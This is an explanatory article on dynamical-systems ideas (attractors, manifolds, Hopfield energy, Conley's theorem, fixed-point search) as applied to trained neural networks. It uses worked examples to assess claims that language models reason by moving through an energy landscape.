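# Attractors and manifolds in trained neural networks, and what they show about reasoning

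## States, attractors and manifolds in a neural network

At every moment while it runs, a neural network holds a long list of numbers, and each step of the computation replaces that list with another. Researchers who study trained networks often treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per number, so a run of the network becomes a path through that space. They describe these paths with terms from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies things that change by a rule. Some paths settle on *attractors*, and many stay on curves or curved surfaces of low dimension, called *manifolds*.

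Some researchers conclude that a network reasons by moving through an internal landscape, though their claims vary in strength. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded the internal states of large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. These states lay on surfaces that often had fewer than ten dimensions, within spaces that had thousands, and the paper concludes that reasoning is "a low-dimensional dynamical process". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, study models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and claim that states which have stopped changing "signify the completion of the reasoning process". Yan (2025) makes the strongest claim in *External Hippocampus*, that a model's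 internal space forms "a complex energy landscape" in which successful reasoning follows low-energy paths to the solution and failed reasoning gets stuck in a local dip.

The word "inference" has two meanings. In logic and ordinary English, an inference is a conclusion that somebody draws from premises. In machine learning, inference is the use of a finished model, as opposed to its training. IBM's *What is AI inference?* defines it as using a trained model to make predictions on new data, and by that definition a spam filter performs inference each time it sorts a message. Ma and colleagues use "inference-time" dynamics in the engineering sense, to mean states recorded while the model ran. A regularity in such states might hold for any run, including one in which the model recites a memorised name, so connecting it with drawing conclusions requires a further argument. The phrase "running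 the model" can cover the engineering sense, which leaves "inference" for the logical one.

Strictly, a network's "landscape" is an energy function, which gives each state a single number that never rises as the network updates, so the state moves downhill. The word is also used loosely for a network's attractors and the regions that lead to them. Many networks have a landscape in this loose sense but no known energy function.

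### The rule that moves a state

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, a review of the neuroscience in which much of this vocabulary grew up, define a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that determine how they change. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the *state*. In a network that works in discrete steps, the rule is a function F, the *update map*, which turns the present state into the next one:

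x(t+1) = F(x(t))

If the network receives an input, F also depends on that input. The simplest case is a constant input. Applying F repeatedly to a starting state x(0) gives a *trajectory* x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. A *fixed point* is a state x\* that F leaves unchanged, so F(x\*) = x\*.

A network with a single unit already shows most of what matters. Let the unit feed back on itself with weight 2:

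x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The equation x = tanh(2x) has three solutions, so the network has three fixed points: 0, about 0.957 and about −0.957. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, then hardly changes. One that starts at −0.1 goes through the same values with minus signs. A trajectory stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0.

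The slope of the map explains the difference. At a fixed point x, the slope of tanh(2x) equals 2(1 − x²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles with each step and the state moves away from 0. At the two outer points it is about 0.17, so a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0017 in one step. With many units, the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the update map, replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues give the factors by which small displacements in particular directions grow or shrink (complex eigenvalues also rotate them). A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1 and unstable if any has absolute value above 1. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

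An *attractor* is a state or set of states that nearby states approach under repeated updates. Its *basin* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The one-unit network has two attractors, whose basins are the positive and the negative numbers, so the sign of the starting value determines which attractor the network approaches. The network therefore computes and stores the sign of a number and discards its size.

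The *fixed-point residual* is the distance between a state and its successor. It is zero at a fixed point, and researchers often use a small residual as a sign that a network has settled. This can mislead, because the residual is also small near an unstable fixed point. In the example, the residual at x = 0.001 is about 0.001, smaller than at x = 0.954, even though the state is about to move away from the unstable point.

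Mathematicians usually require more of an attractor than that nearby states eventually approach it. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on iterated maps, sets three conditions for an attracting set. The map must carry the set onto itself, every state in some neighbourhood must end up at the set, and states that start close enough must stay close along the way. The last two conditions are independent. The notes give an example of a map of the circle under which every point ends up at a single point, yet points just to one side of it first travel almost all the way round. The definition that Yang and colleagues use requires only eventual approach, and their paper introduces a fixed point as "a particularly important type of attractor", although the fixed point at 0 in the one-unit network is not an attractor. The paper later defines stable fixed points separately,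 and its training method aims at those, but the looser wording is common in writing about neural networks.

The word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go; nothing located in the attractor pulls them in. The lecture notes make this point in a footnote, in reply to evolutionary biologists who objected that the word suggested a supernatural or purposive mechanism steering evolution. The same caution applies to the phrase "drawn towards an answer".

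### Cycles and lines of fixed points

An attractor can contain more than one state. If the sign in the example is changed, to x(t+1) = −tanh(2x(t)), almost every trajectory ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957 forever. *Definitions about attracting and repelling* (2001), a university handout, calls this a periodic attractor and tests for it by treating two applications of the map as a single step. In a system that changes continuously, the counterpart is an attracting *limit cycle*, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. The residual in the example stays near 1.9 however long the network runs, so a network can reach its attractor and still keep changing state. Large networks with strong asymmetric connections can also have chaotic attractors, on which the states never repeat.

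In a *continuous attractor* the fixed points form an unbroken line, ring or surface. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, set two requirements: every state on the manifold is a fixed point, and the fixed points are stable for displacements off the manifold and neutral for displacements along it. Their first example has two units that inhibit each other and changes continuously in time. While both activities lie between 0 and 1, each changes at the same rate:

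dx₁/dt = dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁ − x₂

The states where x₁ + x₂ = 1 form a line of fixed points. The difference between the two activities never changes, and any error in their sum decays exponentially at rate 2. A state pushed from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) therefore returns, while one pushed along the line to (0.7, 0.3) stays there. This makes such a network useful as a memory for a quantity that can take any value in a range, because it corrects deviations from the line and preserves changes along it.

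Ságodi and colleagues show that almost any small change to the weights breaks a line attractor into one stable fixed point, or into two with an unstable one between them. A "ghost" of the line remains, which states still approach quickly and then drift along very slowly. Over a short enough period, this is indistinguishable from a true line attractor. Real and trained networks therefore have approximate continuous attractors at best. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes one in a network trained to classify the sentiment of text.

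### Where states lie, and what happens to a displaced state

A *manifold* is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent inside a larger space. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space but has intrinsic dimension 2, because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it. Software can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of recorded states from the distances between neighbouring states, without using the update map.

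That convenience also limits the method. Recordings can show that states lie on a manifold without showing whether a displaced state would return to it, as it would if the manifold were an attractor. For example, suppose a state has two numbers, x and y, and x follows the tanh rule above. In one network y halves at every step, and in another y never changes. If both start from the same x with y = 0, their recordings are identical, and every state lies on the line y = 0. If y is then set to 0.4 in the middle of a run, it falls back towards 0 through 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in the first network but stays at 0.4 in the second. No analysis of the original recordings could distinguish the two networks. That requires either an *intervention*, which is a change made to the state while the network runs, or the update map itself, from which one can compute the Jacobian.

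Khona and Fiete use three criteria for attractors in the brain: states are localised on or around a low-dimensional set, displaced states flow quickly back to it, and the set stays the same over time and across conditions, even after the input that might have shaped it is removed. Localisation alone shows little, because low-dimensional inputs produce low-dimensional states in almost any circuit. They don't consider a quick return enough either, because a circuit that merely receives a low-dimensional projection from elsewhere will also erase perturbations, with no feedback of its own. They treat invariance as the decisive test, and their best case that passes it is the circuit that tracks which way a rodent's head is pointing. The circuit's states form a ring, displaced states flow back to the ring, and the ring is the same in waking and in REM sleep.

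Artificial networks inherit structure from their inputs in a similar way. Recurrent networks update one state as inputs arrive. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) argues that these inputs constrain the topology of the manifold of states, while the manifold's finer geometry reflects the computation. So a manifold can be informative without being an attractor. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) proves a theorem about the dimension of an "attractor manifold" but then says this manifold "may not be a true attractor" and that other methods are needed to establish its stability.

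By this standard, Ma and colleagues' finding is about where the models' states lie. They argue that the low dimension is not a fixed limit of the models, because the stored vectors for the models' vocabularies have an intrinsic dimension close to the full width of the space, so the compression must arise while the model runs. But when they gave the models questions from more of the thirteen subject groups they had made from an exam-style benchmark, the measured dimension rose, faster in some models than in others. The measured dimension therefore depends at least partly on how varied the inputs are. They also acknowledge that models with lower dimension do not reliably reason better, so they add two further quantities to their account.

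### What counts as time in a language model

Attractors are defined for systems that change over a sequence of steps, and a language model has several such sequences. Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*; the three-billion-parameter Qwen model that Yan studied has 36. Each layer updates each token's list using that list and the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model writes a *chain of thought*, the intermediate text before its answer, one token at a time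 in this way.

The definitions fit a network that applies the same weights repeatedly, with each application counting as one time step. A *looped model* does this by sending its hidden states through one block of layers several times before it answers. Yang and colleagues write this as h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)), where h joins the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt. In their small addition model, each token's hidden state has 512 numbers, so a ten-token prompt gives a state of 5,120 numbers. Because the map and the size of the state stay the same at every step, fixed points, basins and Jacobians have the same meaning as for the single tanh unit, and an experimenter can run the loop for as long as she likes to see where the state goes. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which proposes models built around such fixed points, cites an analysis by Blayney and colleagues in which the trajectories of the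 vast majority of tokens in looped language models converged to a fixed point. The definitions also apply to small looped networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. If the block runs only once, the looped model reduces to an ordinary transformer and there is no iteration to study.

One can treat the successive layers of an ordinary transformer as time steps. Each layer has its own weights, so the map changes at every step, and a state that one layer would leave unchanged may well move at the next. The stack also ends after a few dozen steps, so a trajectory has no long run in which to settle. States can still move closer together as they pass through the layers. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) starts from the observation that prompts on one subject, such as the Python programming language, cluster at particular layers, and treats the layers as an iterated function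 system, a family of maps applied in succession. The paper calls this explanation "meaningful (or at worst, plausible)", which seems about the right degree of confidence for an analogy.

The remaining candidate is the generated text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) defines a reasoning trajectory as the sequence of final-layer hidden states at successive tokens of a chain of thought. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) takes one state per sentence and models the sequence as a system with a drift, random noise and switches between regimes. The weights stay the same from token to token, but the next hidden state depends on all of the growing text, so the current hidden state alone does not determine it. The random choice of each token also adds noise that the tanh example lacks. Yan's trajectories differ even more from that example, because a separate program produces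 their points by converting each written step into 384 numbers, instead of using the hidden states of the model under study. Yan then groups similar steps into the "states" of a map.

Some studies track hidden states across both generation steps and layers. Ma and colleagues form a separate trajectory at each layer from the hidden states at successive generation steps, and report that the dimension of these trajectories falls from layer to layer. The "collapse" they describe therefore happens across layers rather than over the course of the text.

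## When a network has an energy landscape

The standard example of a network with an energy landscape in the strict sense is the physicist John Hopfield's model of memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. For example, such a memory should recover the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". Hopfield made each stored item an attractor, so that a state containing part of the item moves to the complete one.

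### Hopfield's network and why its energy falls

The network has N units, each of which has one of two values. Hopfield used 0 and 1, but 1 and −1 make the arithmetic shorter and leave the argument the same. The connection from unit j to unit i has weight wᵢⱼ, and no unit connects to itself. Units update one at a time, in random order. The updating unit adds up its weighted inputs,

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

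and its value sᵢ becomes 1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if hᵢ is negative. If hᵢ is exactly 0, the value stays as it was. To store a pattern p, Hopfield sets each weight wᵢⱼ to the product pᵢpⱼ, and to store several patterns he adds their products together. Two units that usually have the same value in the patterns thus get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. The weights are symmetric, meaning that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ.

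The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A pair of units lowers the energy if the product of their values has the same sign as the weight between them, and raises it otherwise.

To see that the energy never rises, suppose that unit i changes by an amount Δsᵢ while all the others stay put. Only the terms that contain sᵢ change. Every other unit j occurs in two of these, once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ. Since the two weights are equal, the terms add up and cancel the factor ½, which leaves

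ΔE = −Δsᵢ hᵢ

Under the update rule, sᵢ increases only if hᵢ is positive and decreases only if hᵢ is negative. The product Δsᵢhᵢ is therefore positive whenever a unit changes, and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states and can never return to one it has left, because the energy would have to rise, so it eventually reaches a fixed point.

Take a network of three units that stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1). The storage rule gives w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, so the energy is

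E = −(s₁s₂ − s₁s₃ − s₂s₃)

If the network starts at (1, −1, −1), one value is wrong and the energy is 1. Units 1 and 3 both have an input of 0 and stay as they are. Unit 2 has an input of 1 + 1 = 2, so it flips from −1 to 1. This puts the network at the stored pattern, where the energy is −3. The formula for ΔE gives the same drop of 4, because unit 2 changed by 2 and had an input of 2.

The reversed pattern (−1, −1, 1) also has energy −3, because reversing all the signs leaves every product of two values unchanged. It is therefore an attractor, although nobody stored it. The other six states have energy 1, and each is one flip away from either the stored pattern or its reverse. The network ends up at whichever is closer. If the task is to recall the stored pattern, the reverse is a *spurious attractor*, an attractor that represents a wrong answer.

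Larger networks have other spurious attractors. Hopfield stored five random patterns in networks of 30 units and started them from random states. About 85% of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its reverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended at stable states with no obvious meaning. He also found that recall deteriorates badly once the number of patterns exceeds about 15% of the number of units. With 15 patterns in 100 units, about half of the patterns stayed nearly intact when he started the network exactly on them, and the rest changed into quite different states. The energy fell in the failed runs too. The proof guarantees that the network will stop, but whether it stops at the right answer depends on where the minima are, which is determined by the weights.

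### Symmetry and the order of updates

Without symmetry the proof fails, and a very small network shows why. Let two units have weights w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1. Unit 1 then copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1. In each of the four possible states exactly one unit is due to change, so the order of updates makes no difference to the path:

(1, 1) → (1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, 1)

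No function of the state can fall at every step of this path, because the path returns to its starting state after four steps, where the function would have to be lower than its own value. Hopfield's formula contains only the sum of the two weights, which is 0, so it gives all four states an energy of 0. A constant energy never rises, so it technically satisfies the definition of an energy function, but it doesn't help predict where the state goes.

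Updating one unit at a time matters as well. If two units have symmetric weights w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 and both update at once, a network that starts at (1, −1) alternates between that state and (−1, 1) forever. If the units take turns, the first update makes their values equal and the network stops changing.

Symmetry is sufficient for the proof, but a network can have attractors without it. Hopfield gave networks of 30 units random weights between −1 and 1, with no symmetry, and started them from random states. In 50 trials with one such set of weights, every run ended in one of two or three ways. Most often the network reached a stable state, but occasionally it alternated between two states or wandered irregularly among a small group of similar ones. Hopfield explained that without symmetry, a change in the energy has two parts, one that is always negative and one that averages zero if the weights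 are random. The energy therefore tends to fall but sometimes rises, as it would in a symmetric network with some noise. Trained networks seldom have symmetric weights, and finding attractors in one does not show that it has an energy of Hopfield's kind.

Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, extended the proof to units whose outputs vary smoothly and change continuously in time. If the weights are symmetric, an energy again falls until all motion stops, so the network cannot oscillate or behave chaotically. The state usually doesn't take the steepest path down. On Hopfield's contour map of a two-unit network, the arrows of motion do not cross the contours at right angles, so the energy function constrains the direction of movement without fully determining it.

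### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

The 1982 network holds few patterns for its size. Later designs, known as *modern Hopfield networks*, use energy functions that are more sharply peaked around the stored patterns, and they can hold far more. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version whose states and patterns are lists of real numbers. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the current state is ξ, the energy is, apart from a constant,

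E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

The dot product xᵢ·ξ measures how well a pattern matches the state, and β is a positive number that sets how much a better match counts. The first term makes the energy low near the patterns, and the second prevents the state from growing without limit. The retrieval rule is

ξ(t+1) = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ(t)) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ(t))

A function called *softmax* produces the weights pᵢ. They are positive and add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, in which the best matches count most.

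Here the energy falls for a different reason than in the 1982 network. The first term is concave, so its tangent plane at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with this plane turns the energy into a bowl that touches the true energy at the current state and is never below it. The bottom of the bowl is the next state in the retrieval rule. The bowl is no higher there than at the current state, and the true energy is no higher than the bowl, so the update cannot raise the energy. This holds even when all the numbers in the state change at once.

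The one-unit network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) is a modern Hopfield network. It stores two patterns, 1 and −1, with β = 2, and their weighted average is tanh(2x). It therefore has an energy function, which equals 0.5 at the unstable fixed point 0 and about 0.337 at each of the two attractors, including the constant that Ramsauer and colleagues use. Along the trajectory that starts at 0.1, the energy falls from 0.495 through 0.481, 0.441, 0.375 and 0.341 to 0.337. The attractors lie at 0.957 and −0.957 instead of 1 and −1, so retrieval has a small error. If β is 1 or less, the only fixed point is 0, the average of the two patterns.

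Ramsauer and colleagues find the same possibilities in general. A pattern that is well separated from the others has its own fixed point nearby, a group of similar patterns can share one near their average, and if no pattern stands out, a single fixed point lies near the average of them all. They also prove that if a state starts close enough to a well-separated pattern, one update brings it very near that pattern's fixed point. The remaining distance shrinks exponentially as the pattern's separation from the others grows.

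Fast retrieval matters because the paper's best-known result relates retrieval to *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The model multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of a query with each key, divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and converts the results to weights with softmax. The output is the weighted average of the values. If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state and β = 1/√d, the attention weights equal the weights pᵢ in the retrieval rule.

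One step of attention thus corresponds to one step of retrieval, with a qualification. Retrieval produces an average of keys, and attention produces an average of values. Ramsauer and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the retrieved pattern by another matrix, and they note that a transformer learns its value matrix separately. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) gives the case in which the match is exact: a single attention head whose projection matrices are all the identity, so that query, key and value are plain copies of the hidden state. (A *head* is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.)

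In the one-unit example, each token is a single number, so the value matrix is too. If that number is −1, the rule becomes x(t+1) = −tanh(2x(t)), and the state ends up alternating between two values. As with the cycle of four states, no function of the state can fall at every step. Attention with an arbitrary value matrix is therefore not guaranteed to lower an energy function, even if a model applies the same step repeatedly.

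An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat the step either. Each layer has its own matrices and therefore its own energy, which the previous layer's step may well have raised. The stored patterns also change, because they are the keys of the tokens in the current prompt, and each layer recomputes them from hidden states that the previous layer has altered. Between attention steps, the model adds the output of several heads to the old hidden state and passes the sum through a further network, and the theorem covers neither operation. The result therefore assigns an energy to each query in each head, with a guarantee for one step under restricted conditions. It does not provide a single function that decreases from the first layer to the last, let alone over a chain of thought.

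The correspondence is still useful for describing and designing attention heads, and neither use requires the whole transformer to have an energy. Ramsauer and colleagues use their classification of fixed points to describe transformer heads, and report that heads in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, while those in higher layers average over subsets. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general modern Hopfield network, of which self-attention is the limiting case where one group of variables adjusts instantly. Removing that limit gives a new kind of attention layer.

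### Models that descend a learned energy

One can also build the landscape into a model and train its shape. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, use a transformer to compute an energy E(x, ŷ) from a context x, such as the text so far, and a candidate prediction ŷ, such as a set of probabilities for the next token. A low energy is supposed to mean that the candidate fits the context. The model begins with a random candidate and improves it by gradient descent:

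ŷ(i+1) = ŷ(i) − α ∇E(x, ŷ(i))

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate, and α is the step size. The prediction is the state that moves through the landscape, and the context stays fixed during the descent. Each new token changes the context and therefore the landscape.

During training, the model runs several of these steps, and an ordinary loss function compares the final candidate with the correct answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights by differentiating through the whole descent, which requires gradients of gradients. The loss sets no target value for the energy itself, so the energy gets its shape from the requirement that descent end near the correct answer.

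Gladstone and colleagues found that they needed additional techniques to make the landscape usable. They added random noise to the steps, randomly varied the size and number of steps, and reused earlier candidates as starting points to imitate longer descents. On a bracket-matching test, they measured how much extra computation reduced *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. With all the techniques, taking more steps reduced perplexity by 7.19%. Also descending from several starting points and keeping the lowest-energy result increased the reduction to 18.7%. With a fixed step size, the two gains almost vanished, at −1.47% and 0.19%. Removing the noise raised the gain from extra steps alone to 17.2% but lowered the combined gain to 17.0%.

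Comparing several candidates tests the landscape more directly than the length of the descent does. Picking the candidate with the lowest energy improved predictions, which it would not have done if energy were unrelated to prediction quality. The benefit grew with training, from 4–8% to 10–14%. The energy was also lower for easily predicted words such as "the" and "but" than for words such as "fox" and "problem", where it often failed to settle.

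The paper reports that its energy-based model improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer recipe as training was scaled up along six axes, including data and model size. Extra steps improved language performance by up to 29%, whereas the standard model cannot use more computation on a single token. In one comparison, the energy-based model had a slightly worse perplexity on its training text (33.43 against 31.36, where lower is better) but did better on three of four other datasets. One of the three was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where its perplexity was 43.3 against 49.6. A separate version for images removed noise better than a diffusion model of comparable design, with 99% fewer passes through the network.

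Gladstone and colleagues call the descent "System 2 Thinking", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Their models predicted text better, including the text of mathematics problems, but the results don't show that the models solved the problems. They measured perplexity because their models were too small to reach high accuracy on many of the tests. The largest had 800 million parameters, and they extrapolated from these results to argue that the advantage would persist in much larger models. The models also needed more compute to train and run, and a poor choice of step size often made training unstable.

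Even when a network has a built-in energy, a step can raise it. A step that is too long can overshoot a valley and land higher on the other side, and added noise can push the candidate uphill. Training also tends to produce a landscape with one broad valley around the answer. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that this is why the models struggle when many different answers are good, as in generating an image of a given kind of object. Hopfield's memory, by contrast, depends on many separate valleys.

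### Conley's theorem

So far the energy has come from a formula or from training. But when a network's states settle down, some landscape is almost always guiding them in a weak sense, by a theorem of the mathematician Charles Conley. *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2000) states that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has a function that strictly decreases along trajectories outside the "chain recurrent set". A *flow* is a system that changes continuously in time, and a *compact* space is, roughly, closed and bounded, so states cannot run off to infinity. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) presents the version for repeated application of a continuous map, which covers most networks that reuse the same weights, as long as their states stay within bounds.

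A state is *chain recurrent* if, for every positive distance ε, however small, the system can return to it by repeatedly applying the map and shifting each result by less than ε. Every fixed point and every state on a cycle is chain recurrent. In the tanh network, the only chain recurrent states are the three fixed points, so Conley's function falls everywhere else. In the two-unit network with the cycle, all four states are chain recurrent, and the function has the same value at each.

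Norton gives a less obvious example with two maps of a circle, each of which has one fixed point at the top and one at the bottom. In the first map, points on both sides move up towards the top, and there is a function that falls all the way. In the second, points on the right move up towards the top while points on the left move down towards the bottom, so they all travel the same way round. Every trajectory of the second map still ends at a fixed point, but tiny errors are enough to carry a point past both fixed points and back to where it started, so every point is chain recurrent. No continuous function can fall along all the trajectories, since the top and the bottom would each have to be lower than the other. So the fact that every trajectory settles at a fixed point doesn't show that a landscape with any slope exists.

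Where Conley's function does have a slope, its construction shows how little it explains. Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, gives a short proof for continuous maps that have a continuous inverse. For each attractor A he takes the matching *repeller* A\*, the set of states that never approach A, and assigns to each state x the number

d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A\*))

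where d is distance. This is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller. It might rise for a while along a trajectory, so Franks replaces it with the highest value that it reaches at any time from the present onwards, which can only stay level or fall. He then averages this over all later states, with decreasing weights, to make the fall strict, and adds up the functions for all the attractors. To calculate the result for a given state, one must already know where the attractors are and what will happen to the state for the rest of time. The function summarises the behaviour of the system and cannot serve as independent evidence of what causes it.

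Saying that a network "has a landscape" explains little unless someone specifies the function independently of the trajectories it is meant to explain, and derives a prediction from it that could be false. Hopfield's energy meets both conditions. Anyone can calculate it from the weights before the network runs, and it predicts that the network will never cycle and which states it can stop at. The energy in Gladstone and colleagues' models comes from a network that can score a candidate without running the descent. In their tests, low-energy candidates were better, as predicted. The "attractor landscape" of the puzzle solvers called Equilibrium Reasoners is a landscape only in the loose sense, so it needs no such function.

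Yan's claim that failed reasoning gets stuck in a dip requires an energy landscape. If a researcher assigned low energy to the regions where recorded states spend most of their time, saying that states get stuck at low energy would only restate where they were recorded. The claim would become informative if the same energy function correctly predicted new runs, or how large a push a stuck state needs to escape. Other researchers calculate energy from a language model's output probabilities. This defines energy independently of where the states spend their time, but it doesn't show whether the energy falls as the model works.

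## Finding fixed points in trained recurrent networks and autoencoders

Few trained networks have an energy function that anyone can write down, so researchers usually search numerically for fixed points to find where the states settle. Sussillo and Barak introduced the standard method in *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They designed it for recurrent networks, which apply the same update map F at every time step.

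### How the search works

Running a network until it stops changing reveals its stable fixed points. It does not reveal *saddle points*, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others. Saddles matter because they often lie on the boundary between two basins. To find fixed points of every kind, Sussillo and Barak minimise

q(x) = ½|F(x) − x|²

This is half the square of the fixed-point residual, so it is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. (Their own networks change continuously in time, and there the velocity takes the place of F(x) − x.)

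Minimising q can lead to a different fixed point than running the network does. In the tanh network, a run that starts at 0.1 moves away from the unstable point 0 and ends at 0.957. Gradient descent on q from 0.1 goes to 0, because the residual shrinks in that direction. It finds 0.957 only if it starts above about 0.44.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
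2. Pick several hundred of these states and minimise q from each one, holding the network's input constant.
3. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen threshold, and discard duplicates.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and find its eigenvalues.

An eigenvalue λ changes a small displacement along its direction by a factor of |λ| per step, which gives a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

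steps. This is the time in which the displacement changes by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000, so an eigenvalue close to 1 means a long memory. The angle of a complex eigenvalue gives the speed of rotation: at 0.1 radians per step, a full turn takes about 63 steps.

Some searches end at a *slow point*, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables whose two fixed points merge and vanish as a parameter changes. Afterwards q still has a minimum where they used to be, and trajectories funnel through that region and slow down. Linearising at a slow point is reasonable if the remaining drift is negligible over the length of the task, for example if the state needs 10,000 steps to drift away and the task lasts 100.

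The search may not find every fixed point, and it can easily miss an attractor that the recorded runs never came near. A limit cycle has no fixed points on it, so at best the search finds a point inside the loop. The fixed points are also specific to one constant input and may differ for another. The Jacobian describes the dynamics only near a given point, so it is little help in understanding a computation that takes place far from any slow region.

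### A memory with eight stable states

The method became popular because it explained networks that nobody had designed by hand. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of that input's latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. So the network must be able to store any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs.

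The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination, and lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just beside them led to the stored combinations on either side. The last two each had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and ended at the new memory. This is better evidence than a plot of the fixed points alone, because the saddle's position explains how the network responds to pulses weaker than any in the task.

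They also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input setting the frequency. For each input, the search found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the loop the state travels around. The state never visits this point, yet the rotation rate computed from the Jacobian there closely matched the target frequency. Linearisation therefore worked surprisingly far from the fixed point, though this is not guaranteed in other networks.

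### Adding up evidence along a line

A network that adds up a stream of numbers must keep a running total. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives two noisy streams and a constant cue that indicates which one to add up. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues had analysed this kind of task in 2013 to explain recordings from the prefrontal cortex.

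In both studies, simple recurrent networks had an approximate line of fixed points, with one eigenvalue near 1 for displacements along the line. The network stores its total as a position on this line. A made-up update rule shows how it can filter out the other stream. In one context, a displacement (x, y) becomes (x + 0.5y, 0.5y) at each step. The y part shrinks towards 0 while the sum x + y stays constant, so the displacement approaches (x + y, 0). A push of (1, 1) from the first stream therefore leaves a lasting displacement of 2 along the line, while a push of (1, −1) from the second stream fades to nothing.

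Now suppose the other cue changes the rule to (x − 0.5y, 0.5y). This preserves x − y, so the network retains the second stream and loses the first. Both streams reach the network in both contexts, and the line of fixed points is the same. But the *left eigenvector* of the Jacobian, which determines how much each part of a push contributes to the lasting change, is (1, 1) under the first cue and (1, −1) under the second. Two networks can therefore have the same fixed points and compute different things.

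The same five researchers found a line attractor in networks that process real text. For *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, they trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a network with *gates* that control what it stores and forgets, trained on Yelp reviews. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Displacements of the network's state along the curve lasted about 1,000 tokens, and the next slowest to decay lasted about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from its beginning to its end.

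Words such as "great" pushed the state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. Analysis of the left eigenvector confirmed that these pushes had lasting effects. The paper concludes that the networks mostly count positive and negative words.

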